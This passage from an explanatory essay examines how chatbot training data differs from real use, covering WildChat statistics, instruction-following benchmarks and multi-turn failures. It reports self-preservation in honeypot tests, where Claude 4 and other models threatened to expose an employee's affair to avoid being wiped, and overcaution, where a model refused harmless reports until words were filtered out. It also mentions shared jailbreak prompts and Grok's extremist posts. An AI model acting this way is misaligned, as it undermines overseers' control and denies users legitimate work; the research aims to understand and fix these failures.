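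Part of the apparent increase in conversation length comes from differences in counting and selection. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of eight turns in its own conversations and two in WildChat, but it seems to count each message as a turn, so the medians would be four exchanges and one exchange. People may also be more inclined to share a long, interesting conversation than a quick question. The collections therefore show that long conversations are common enough to matter, but they are poor evidence of how fast conversations are getting longer.

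In a long conversation, the model's input includes its own earlier replies, which a collection of single prompts cannot contain. In WildChat, the average user message has 296 tokens and the average reply 441. At those lengths, a user's fourth request comes with about 2,200 tokens of history, more than InstructGPT could take as input. Three fifths of that history is the model's replies. If the model misinterpreted the first request, its mistake is part of the context for the fourth.

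The topic can also change suddenly. One WildChat user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, and in the next message asked for code for a web page that splits a bill. A training set of separate prompts has no examples showing whether the first message should still affect the model's tone in the second reply.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages over a long period. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest model remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

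The company that made these statements had the best view of the failures and little reason to exaggerate them, but the statements don't establish the cause. Training may have included too few long conversations, which would be a coverage gap. A model might also lose track of a long text for reasons that more examples wouldn't fix, and users who talk to a chatbot for hours about suicide may ask harder questions than those who mention it once. The October figure suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but a model that is 95% reliable could still fail in 5,000 of 100,000 such conversations.

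### Public collections of conversations

Researchers outside the large companies rarely see real traffic, so they rely on collections such as WildChat. Zhao and colleagues ran a website where anyone could use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free, without an account, if they agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. People from about 205,000 internet addresses agreed between April 2023 and May 2024. The table compares WildChat with four other collections. "Toxic" in the table means that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the user's message.

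| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Average user message | Share in English | Toxic user messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 tokens | All | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 tokens | All | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Online contributors | 33 tokens | 56% | 0.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot users | 70 tokens | 78% | 3.1% |
| WildChat | Chatbot users | 296 tokens | 53% | 6.1% |

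Chatbot users sometimes write less than people who invent prompts. Messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, are shorter on average than those in Dolly. But the length of users' messages can vary far more, with a standard deviation of 1,609 tokens in WildChat compared with 15 in Alpaca. The clearest difference is that toxic requests are almost absent from Dolly, which experts wrote, and Alpaca, which a language model wrote.

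Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each collection covers the others. They trained a separate copy of a small model on the opening prompts from each collection, then measured how much probability each copy gave to the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat gave higher probability to the Open Assistant and ShareGPT prompts than any copy trained on a different collection, and came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. Real conversations covered much of what people and models had invented for training. But WildChat is much larger than most of the other collections, which may explain part of its advantage.

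Some of WildChat's toxic requests came from prompts that users copied from the internet to get around the chatbots' restrictions. One of these prompts appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users, and the reply was toxic 62% of the time. Removing exact duplicates, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would hide how often such a prompt occurs. People share prompts that work, so an input can become more common in use because it makes a model fail.

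WildChat's website was on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and links to it spread on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues expect the data to overrepresent people from the technology industry and particular Reddit communities. They also expect that anonymity attracted toxic conversations, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) adds that the website's setup may have encouraged people to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks. A quarter of WildChat's users are in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. WildChat leaves out people who would not let strangers read their conversations, and anything that depends on an account, such as a memory of earlier chats.

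Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later version of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, with Microsoft's records of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. WildChat's users mostly resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Over the study period, which began in 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations and from 32% to 17% of WildChat conversations. From September 2024 on, WildChat contains huge numbers of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, apparently sent by programs using the free access. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that tools and findings derived from WildChat may not generalize to the average user.

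Copilot use isn't representative of chatbot use in general either, since people ask a search engine's chatbot the kinds of things they would ask a search engine, and the study covered only its English-language interface. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat WildChat as a representative sample. WildChat is better evidence that a kind of input exists than of how common it is.

### How the inputs change

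Even a perfect sample of today's traffic would go out of date. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

The topics changed too. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% to 24% of use between July 2024 and July 2025, while looking for information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help, which includes programming and mathematics, fell from 12% to about 5%. Requests for technical help still roughly doubled, because the total number of messages grew more than fivefold.

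On OpenRouter, programming's share of tokens instead grew from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving from ChatGPT to specialized coding tools. The OpenRouter figure exaggerates how many requests are about programming, because longer requests contain more tokens. If programming prompts are three to four times as long as others, as Aubakirova and colleagues report, half the tokens correspond to between a fifth and a quarter of the requests. Still, a model that serves both a chatbot and a coding tool has two deployment distributions that can change in opposite directions, and averaging them doesn't give an accurate description of either one.

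Researchers disagree about who causes such changes. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the decline in the share of work messages mainly to changes within groups of users who signed up in the same period. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits in six months. Copilot use as a whole changed about three times as much, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users.

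Both studies can be right because they covered different products, periods and kinds of change. A cohort's mix of uses can also change even if each person keeps using ChatGPT for the same things, for example if those who use it for recipes start sending more messages than those who use it for spreadsheets. OpenAI more recently found that people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up, but this doesn't settle the question because a running total can never fall. The answer would affect how developers collect data, because if newcomers cause the change, even recent prompts from established users won't reflect it.

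New features cause more abrupt changes. When ChatGPT gained better image generation in spring 2025, the share of messages about images and other media jumped, then settled well above its old level. It was 2% in July 2024 and just over 7% a year later. After another image release in April 2026, it rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI. Speech is another example, because people interrupt and correct themselves when they speak, which they seldom do in typed prompts. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Fry, reports that 250 million people speak to ChatGPT each week.

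The two kinds of change need different fixes. A developer whose prompts date from June 2024 could match the mix of June 2025 by giving non-work prompts a weight of 0.73 / 0.53, or 1.38, and work prompts a weight of 0.27 / 0.47, or 0.57. Such mild weights reduce precision only slightly, but they correct only the balance between the two groups, not changes within them. If the old prompts contain no requests to edit a photo, however, the developer has to collect or invent some.

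### Training on real traffic

Developers can train on what users send. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning already used customers' prompts, and Meta takes some of the prompts for its character models from real traffic. OpenAI can train on messages from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out.

Training on real prompts removes several differences, because real prompts contain the typing errors, mixed languages and pasted documents that invented prompts lack, and they show roughly how common each topic is. They can also be useful with little processing. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of the small model Llama-2 7B directly on WildChat, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on a test of conversation. Llama-2 Chat, which Meta made from the same base model using human feedback, scored 6.26 but won more often in direct comparisons. The experiment shows that training on raw traffic can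 produce a decent chatbot, but not that raw traffic is better than carefully chosen data.

Users who opt out of training may ask about different things, though the effect on the overall mix is limited. If 20% of messages come from people who opt out, and 15% of their messages concern health compared with 5% of everyone else's, health makes up 7% of all messages but 5% of the training data. Business customers are a bigger problem because OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. Their system prompts, internal documents and tools are among the longest and most complicated inputs, and can be missing from the training data altogether.

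Privacy filters remove further material, and how much depends on the method. OpenAI dropped whole InstructGPT prompts if they contained personal information. WildChat keeps the conversation without the personal details, which *WildFeedback* (2024) lists as names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. From a conversation about a landlord's letter, a model can still learn how to answer the letter, but with the names deleted it gets less practice at tracking which of three people owes the rent.

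Training prompts taken from real traffic are also always somewhat old by the time a model is released, because use continues to change while the developer collects and filters the prompts, then trains and tests the model. Prompts for a feature that doesn't exist yet have to come from employees, testers or another model, so the first real users of a new feature send inputs that no real user has sent before.

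Finally, a recorded conversation depends on the replies of the model that took part in it. The user's fifth message responds to the old model's fourth answer, which a new model might never have given. If the new model would have asked a question in its first reply, the log doesn't contain the user's answer. Likewise, a log shows what happened when the old model searched for a flight, but not what would have happened if it had checked the calendar first. Developers can fill these gaps with simulations, as Nubank did by having software invent consistent results for its agent's tool calls. The new model can then make its own choices, but the simulated customers it practices on write 111 words where real ones write 19.

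## Rare inputs and combinations that training never contains

A developer who trained on a random sample of today's traffic would still miss many requests, because many kinds of input are each rare but together make up a substantial share of use. These kinds of input are called the *long tail*. Suppose 100,000 kinds of request each account for one message in a million. Together they make up a tenth of all messages, but a random sample of 30,000 prompts would miss nearly all of these kinds.

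Training can lack an input for three different reasons:

- *A rare input* belongs to a kind that already existed but that the training sample happened to miss. Someone might ask for a crochet pattern to be converted from British to American terms.
- *A new combination* consists of familiar parts that never occurred together. Training might include messages in Burmese, questions about tax and system prompts for a bank's assistant, but no question about tax that a Burmese speaker asked a bank's assistant.
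- *A new kind of input* did not exist when the developer collected the data. Examples are a question about a law passed last week and the output of a tool released since.

A larger training sample includes more of the rare inputs, but it can't include something that doesn't exist yet. It also still covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, though the model may not need to see most of them.

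### How much of use the sample misses

The *unseen mass* is the probability that the next input is of a kind absent from the sample so far. It might seem impossible to estimate this from the sample alone, but there is a simple way, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

unseen mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of prompts in the sample

If 30,000 prompts contain 9,000 kinds that occur only once, the next prompt has about a 30% chance of being of a new kind. If we remove one of the 30,000 prompts at random, the chance that none of the others shares its kind is exactly 9,000 in 30,000. The removed prompt is like a new one that arrives after the other 29,999, so the next prompt should have about the same chance of being of a new kind. With a sample this large, the estimate is usually off by less than a percentage point.

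The answer depends heavily on how finely the developer sorts the prompts. These invented figures all describe the same 30,000 prompts:

| What counts as one kind | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated unseen mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact wording | 29,100 | 97% |
| The same task, subject and language | 9,000 | 30% |
| The same task and language | 600 | 2% |
| The same broad topic | 3 | 0.01% |

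None of these figures is the true one. As with coverage gaps, the most useful kinds are those whose inputs the model handles similarly, and a developer has to test the model to find them.

The estimate also requires a random sample of use. OpenAI filtered repeated prompts out of InstructGPT's data, so few of the remaining prompts can share a wording. The formula would give an unseen mass close to 100% for the exact wordings of those prompts, even if half of all real requests repeated popular ones. A developer should therefore apply it to raw traffic, before any filtering. Even then, the estimate does not cover new kinds of input, because it assumes that the next prompt comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

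Collecting more data reduces the unseen mass, but often slowly. In many long-tailed distributions, a kind's share falls as a power of its rank. If the hundredth most common kind is a hundred times rarer than the tenth, and the same pattern continues down the list, the unseen mass shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Reducing it from 30% to 3% then takes a hundred times as many prompts, or 3 million.

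### What a single example is worth

Kinds of input that occur only once in training are at the limit of what a model can learn from examples. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) presents a theory of such cases for classification, in which a model assigns a label to each input. A learning algorithm *memorizes* the label of a training example if the trained model gets that example right but would probably get it wrong had the example been left out.

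Feldman argues that memorizing examples that nothing else in the data supports can be necessary, because the main obstacle is often a lack of data on rare and atypical cases rather than errors in the labels. A learner can't tell whether a lone example is a mistake, a fluke, or the only example of a kind that will come up again. If many lone examples are of kinds that will come up again, a learner that ignores all lone examples does worse than one that memorizes them.

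The size of the loss follows from the same kind of counting as the unseen mass. In simplified form, Feldman's result is

error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average share of future use that belongs to a kind seen exactly once. Suppose that, besides the 9,000 kinds seen once, the sample contains 2,250 kinds seen exactly twice. An extension of Good's formula puts the total share of the kinds seen once at 2 × 2,250 / 30,000, or 15%. Each of them then has an average share of one in 60,000. A model that got all 9,000 lone examples wrong would have an error rate at least 15 percentage points above the best achievable one.

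The crochet pattern shows how this could happen. A British "double crochet" is an American "single crochet", which nobody could guess from the ordinary meaning of the words. A single training example that includes the conversion could be enough for the model to produce a usable pattern instead of one with the wrong stitches.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical setting applies to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorization is harmful when many labels are wrong. Chatbots differ further from the theoretical setting because they write responses instead of choosing labels, and their pretraining data may already have included the crochet terms many times.

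Feldman's argument applies only to kinds of request that occur at least once in training, so it doesn't cover the 30% of requests whose kind never occurs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to some of these, arguing that a model that has memorized rare parts separately can sometimes handle a new combination of them. If that is generally true, a combination missing from training is a much less serious problem than a missing part.

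### Why nearly every combination is missing

Take a model that works in 20 languages on 50 topics, with 100 types of system prompt, 30 situations a user might be in, 10 sets of tools and 5 conversation lengths. The number of combinations is

20 × 50 × 100 × 30 × 10 × 5 = 150 million

Even if each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts had a different combination, they would cover only about 0.02% of all combinations. A million prompts would cover at most 0.7%.

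The figure of 150 million combinations is a poor measure of how incomplete training is. Adding one more feature, such as whether the user is polite or curt, would double it without making any request harder. Most of the combinations may also never occur. If 10,000 of them make up 80% of use, a training set that contains only those lacks more than 99.99% of the combinations but only 20% of the requests.

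A more fundamental objection is that the model doesn't need an example of every combination if it can treat the parts independently. A person who speaks French and understands mortgages can explain a mortgage in French the first time somebody asks. The six lists above contain only 215 items, and if each item had the same effect whatever surrounded it, a model would need to learn only 215 effects. With 31,000 prompts spread evenly, even the rarest kind of item, a particular type of system prompt, would have about 310 examples.

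Suppose instead that the right response sometimes depends on a pair of items, such as a particular topic under a particular system prompt. There are 16,150 possible pairs, and each prompt contains 15 of them. If every combination were equally likely, 31,000 prompts would miss only about ten pairs on average. Coverage becomes poor when the response depends on three items. Topics, system prompts and user situations alone form 150,000 triples, and 31,000 prompts can include at most 21% of them. Real prompts are unevenly spread, so they would miss more pairs and triples. But a training set can still contain most of the pairs while lacking nearly all the complete combinations.

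How many parts *interact* therefore matters much more than how many combinations are missing. Parts interact when the right way to handle one depends on another. Nobody has counted these interactions, but some are easy to find.

### When instructions conflict

The operator of a recipe app might tell the model to discuss only cooking. A user then writes that a guest has eaten peanuts and can't breathe properly. The model's training included many rules about staying on topic and many medical emergencies. It should generally follow such rules, but here it should tell the user to call an ambulance.

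A simple scoring model shows why correct behavior in the familiar cases does not determine what the language model will do in this one. The language model helps if the request's score is above zero and declines otherwise. An ordinary request unrelated to cooking starts at 2 points, and an emergency adds 3. The last two columns differ only in how many points the operator's rule subtracts.

| Situation | Right response | Rule subtracts 4 | Rule subtracts 8 |
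| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request, no rule | Help | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary request, rule | Decline | −2 | −6 |
| Emergency, no rule | Help | 5 | 5 |
| Emergency, rule | Help | 1 | −3 |

Both versions behave correctly in the first three situations, so training on those doesn't favor either one. They behave differently only in the fourth, which is missing from training. The same ambiguity exists for a real language model, although it doesn't simply add up points. Adding examples in which a rule and an urgent need conflict would resolve this. The examples probably don't have to cover every language, app and type of emergency.

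*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) provides small-scale evidence on how models handle conflicting instructions. Some of its 444 deliberately impossible prompts asked models, for instance, to avoid the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". All 15 models followed the same three patterns in resolving the conflicts. For example, they favored including a specific word over avoiding a letter, and they tended to obey a prohibition and drop a requirement when the two conflicted.

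The models were consistent when two instructions clashed, which is mildly reassuring. But nothing was at stake in these conflicts, and a consistent preference for prohibitions would cause the failure in the recipe app.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

Instructions may have combined badly in a real case involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that a code update late on July 7 had unexpectedly added "a set of deprecated instructions" that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

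The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that, according to xAI, an outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts, even extremist ones. xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model.

If that account is right, the harm came from the interaction between an instruction to match a post's tone and a post whose author admires Hitler. The same instruction is harmless when the post is about gardening. Grok may have treated the parts independently, applying the instruction to an extremist post as it would to any other. If so, what was missing was an exception to the instruction, as in the recipe app. We therefore can't conclude that Grok failed because its training lacked this combination.

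xAI also had an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a flaw in the model. Giving the same instructions and posts to other companies' models would help to separate the two explanations. If the others refused to join in, Grok's training would be at least partly responsible.

The case is clearer evidence about testing. xAI tests Grok's system prompt before release against the range of personas found on X, according to a copy of the company's longer account on an unofficial page, *groks instructies*. Such tests can cover extremist posts and still miss the problem if someone changes the instructions afterwards.

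### Many instructions at once

A model may fail to follow all of its instructions even when none of them conflict. If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it follows all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If all the errors fell in the same responses, the figure would be 95%, and if no two ever fell in the same response, it would be 50%.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this case by adding between one and ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks. For instance, a blog post about sleep had to have exactly two bullet points, at least 400 words and at least six uses of the letter "m". A program checked whether each instruction was followed. The last two columns of the table show the rates in the first two columns raised to the tenth power.

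| Model | One instruction, alone | Each instruction, among ten | All ten | Forecast from the rate alone | Forecast from the rate among ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% | 100% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 60% | 6% |

The assumption of independent errors holds up well, but 60% is still a bad forecast for following all ten instructions if the 95% success rate comes from testing each instruction alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 95% on single instructions, yet one followed all ten about half the time and the other almost never, because the added instructions made each one much harder for one model than for the other. Harada and colleagues also forecast success using a separate rate for each type of instruction. Those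 forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points when the rates were measured among ten instructions, compared with 34 points when each instruction was tested alone.

Some of the added difficulty comes from interactions between specific rules. In a second experiment, models wrote short programs under up to six style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines under 80 characters 99% of the time when that was the only rule, and 20% when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The rule to include the MIT License notice may be one cause. The lines in the notice's standard text are nearly 80 characters long, so adding a comment mark at the start can push them over the limit.

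Instructions can also make one another harder to follow without interacting in this way. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and a list of unrelated rules for replacing one word with another. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and the model could handle about 37 rules before it got more than 5% of the replacements wrong. The effect seems to be weaker in stronger models. *LIFT* (2026) places constraints in different parts of a document and finds that constraints in other sections barely affected how well frontier models met a local constraint, while the small GPT-5 nano got steadily worse.

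#### Results for newer models

Newer models can handle more instructions, but they too become less reliable as the number grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules always covered things like the length and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with 10, it would have followed all of them in 77% of essays with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The task itself may explain part of the decline, since each required word leaves less room in an essay of limited length.

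By another measure, models have improved a lot. IFScale, the benchmark that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asks for a business report that includes up to 500 given words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them when given all 500. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test, and its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that the new models it tried included all 500. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when given 5,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit some at around 750.

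GPT-5.5 was also the best model in Vasileva's study, but once there were seven constraints, it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer. These results are compatible with the thousands of instructions in the other test because the instructions are so different. The model can put a required word almost anywhere with little effect on the other words. Vasileva's constraints include an exact number of sentences or a limit on the length of every word, which the model has to respect throughout the text.

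The two scores also measure different things. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 requested words leaves out about 50, so it would fail a test that required all of them. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore means little unless we know what the instructions are and whether missing one matters.

In Arize's test, Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to write the report, and refusals became more likely as the word list grew, even though Arize had chosen harmless words. Arize suspects that a safety filter was reacting to certain combinations of words. To get the report written, Arize had to run the whole vocabulary through a moderation tool and remove the suspicious words, and it still needed many retries.

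Most of these tests use odd requests, but *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes more ordinary ones, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide. On average, the 14 models met 90.6% of such requirements. Tasks had an average of 6.8 requirements, so if errors were independent, about 51% of tasks would pass. The actual rates ranged from 53% to 76.5%, so errors were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks. Even so, the average pass rate fell from 76% for tasks with one to three requirements to 28% for those with 15 to 20.

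AI judges gave most of these verdicts, and they can be lenient. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to ten instructions, it passed 66%, while the checking program passed 21%. A developer who uses an AI grader to train a model on long lists of instructions may therefore reward many responses that break some of the instructions.

#### Is novelty to blame?

These experiments show that models do worse with more instructions, but not that the novelty of a particular combination is the cause. Vasileva's 36 types of constraint allow about 24 million compatible sets of twelve. Training could have included very few of these sets, yet the results follow a smooth curve. With each added constraint, the average success rate on a single constraint fell by about 8% of its previous value. A formula fitted to prompts with up to eight constraints predicted the rate for nine to twelve with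 an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

Harada and colleagues also predicted how often models would follow combinations of instructions that were missing from the data used to fit their formulas. A formula based only on the number of instructions had an error of about 10%. Such simple formulas should be less accurate if new combinations often caused distinct kinds of failure.

This supports the objection to the 150 million combinations, at least for instructions about form. It is weaker evidence about conflicts like the one in the recipe app, because both studies made sure that the instructions in these tests could all be satisfied together. Neither study compared combinations a model had seen in training with similar ones it hadn't, which would be the direct test.

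Vasileva's attempts to improve the results also suggest that the models are limited by how reliably they follow each instruction. Telling them to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Letting them correct their own work, or giving them five attempts, raised the number of constraints they could handle by only one or two. Reasoning before answering helped more in ComplexIF, where it raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate on tasks with strict format constraints from 22% to 38%.

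### One task in several messages

A combination can also be new because familiar content arrives in an unfamiliar form. Most benchmark questions contain everything the model needs, while users often mention an important detail only after the first answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested the effect of such late details by splitting complete questions into pieces.

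One of the questions is about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The numbers follow in later messages, at most one piece per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The experiment covered 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summaries, and ran each ten times on 15 models.

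Scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received the question in pieces, one at a time, instead of all at once, although both versions contained the same facts and required the same skills. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their performance on the complete question, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop.

The drop was mostly a loss of reliability. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi defined a model's *aptitude* as its 90th percentile score across attempts, and its *unreliability* as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem but failed badly on other attempts at the same conversation.

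The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing facts with guesses and keep their first answer even after the user supplied the real facts. Splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message recovered only 15 to 20% of the lost performance.

Unlike the simulated users, real users don't always withhold as much information as possible. Laban and Hayashi still suspect that the simulations underestimate the problem, because the simulated user always supplies every necessary fact eventually and never changes the subject.

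In a newer experiment by Xu and colleagues, with conversations of four to ten user messages, models met format constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the experiments differ in two ways. Xu and colleagues' models wrote only the final response. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier ones, so the tested models rarely had bad guesses of their own to stick to. The users also added requirements to a request that already made sense, while Jay's question can't be answered until the numbers arrive.

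Very long conversations may be a problem whether a model has to follow one constraint or several. In SEQUOR, a benchmark that Kutomanov describes, models followed a single constraint less and less often over 50 turns, and the drop was more than 11% by the end. With several constraints at once, it was more than 38%.

Training can remove much of the difficulty models have with questions divided across several messages. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a model to bring its answer to the last message closer to the one it gave when it had all the facts from the start. For earlier messages, the model learned to imitate replies that waited for more information. This raised the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 71.7%. Accuracy was almost as high (70.1%) when the model had written the waiting replies itself, so the gain didn't depend on a stronger model's examples.

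Training on the missing form of conversation largely fixed the original failure, which suggests that a coverage gap caused much of it. The researchers found consistent trends for five models and on two tasks outside the training domain. A developer may therefore need examples of conversations in which the facts arrive gradually, but not for every task.

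## What a model does where its training gave no example

A coverage gap does harm only if the model handles the missing inputs badly. A language model can respond to any text because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If no training example resembles the input, the model still computes those probabilities from what it learned on other examples.

Take a developer whose safety examples are all chats in which a user asks for something harmful and the model declines. The developer then lets the model manage a company's email. While sorting the inbox, the model comes across a secret it could use for blackmail. It might do one of three things:

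- *Extend the trained behavior.* The chats taught the model not to harm people, so it leaves the secret alone.
- *Fall back on pretraining.* The chats taught it little about situations like this, so it continues the text as its pretraining documents make likely. If the inbox reads like the opening of a thriller, blackmail is a plausible next scene.
- *Extend the wrong feature.* In every chat the harm was in the user's request, so the model learned to decline harmful requests. Nobody has made one here, and nothing it learned counts against blackmail.

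Falling back on pretraining and extending the wrong feature can both lead to blackmail, so researchers can't identify the cause from the failure alone, but experiments can help. If the model is falling back on pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change its behavior even if later training stays the same. If it has learned the wrong feature, changing only that feature should change its behavior. If some part of training has rewarded bad behavior, the model should get worse as that training continues.

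Inputs also differ in how far they are from the training examples. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that recognizes forks. A new fork of a familiar design is only slightly outside the training set, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is far outside it. According to the post, most tests of AI models are only slightly outside the training set. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave when someone puts it in charge of an inbox.

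### InstructGPT's success with code and other languages

InstructGPT is an early example of good generalization. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the model could summarize code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had learned the general idea of following instructions.

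Pretraining probably made this possible. GPT-3's pretraining data already included a good deal of code and foreign-language text, so fine-tuning only had to teach the model how to use what it had learned. Falling back on pretraining can therefore be useful when fine-tuning lacked examples of a skill, but it is riskier when the missing examples are of how to behave, because the internet contains many examples of bad behavior.

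The evidence is thin because OpenAI showed only a few examples and gave no success rates. InstructGPT also generalized poorly in other ways, such as accepting the false premises of questions. It also followed some instructions too faithfully. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

An OpenAI experiment suggests that the range of training examples matters more than their number. OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from one of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, both did slightly worse than a model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations. OpenAI thought this was partly because academic collections are weighted toward tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while about 57% of its customers' requests were for open-ended writing.

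### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

The most detailed study of a model failing where its training gave no example concerns Claude 4, Anthropic's leading family of models in mid-2025. In one fictional test, the model handles email for an organization and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, as did models from other companies. Researchers call a test that tempts a model to misbehave a *honeypot*.

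Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behavior.
- Claude had generalized badly from some other part of its training, such as the part that builds capabilities.
- The safety training had a gap, so Claude reverted to its *pretraining prior*, meaning the expectations it had formed from pretraining text.

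They now think this happened largely because Claude reverted to its pretraining prior. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chats without agentic tool use. In their view, Claude treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction it had learned from.

The researchers give three reasons for their view. In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". It also misbehaved less after extra training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, even though the later fine-tuning stayed the same and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Finally, reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's alignment, even in the baseline version that had received none of the new treatments. If training had been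 rewarding bad behavior, the model's alignment should have worsened.

Each reason leaves some room for doubt. The effect of the name could also mean that Claude had wrongly learned to tie good behavior to a character called Claude, rather than to any role the model plays. The success of the stories doesn't prove that science fiction caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The reinforcement learning runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude had picked up the behavior from its training in other capabilities.

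Reversion to the pretraining prior is still the best of the three explanations, because it predicted that changing the stories alone would help. But it is compatible with Claude having learned a wrong feature. Claude may have learned to behave well as a chat assistant called Claude, and behaved as it had learned to in pretraining whenever the name or the chat was missing.

### Training on reasons instead of the test

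The obvious remedy was to train on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided those means. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over honeypots about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

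| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

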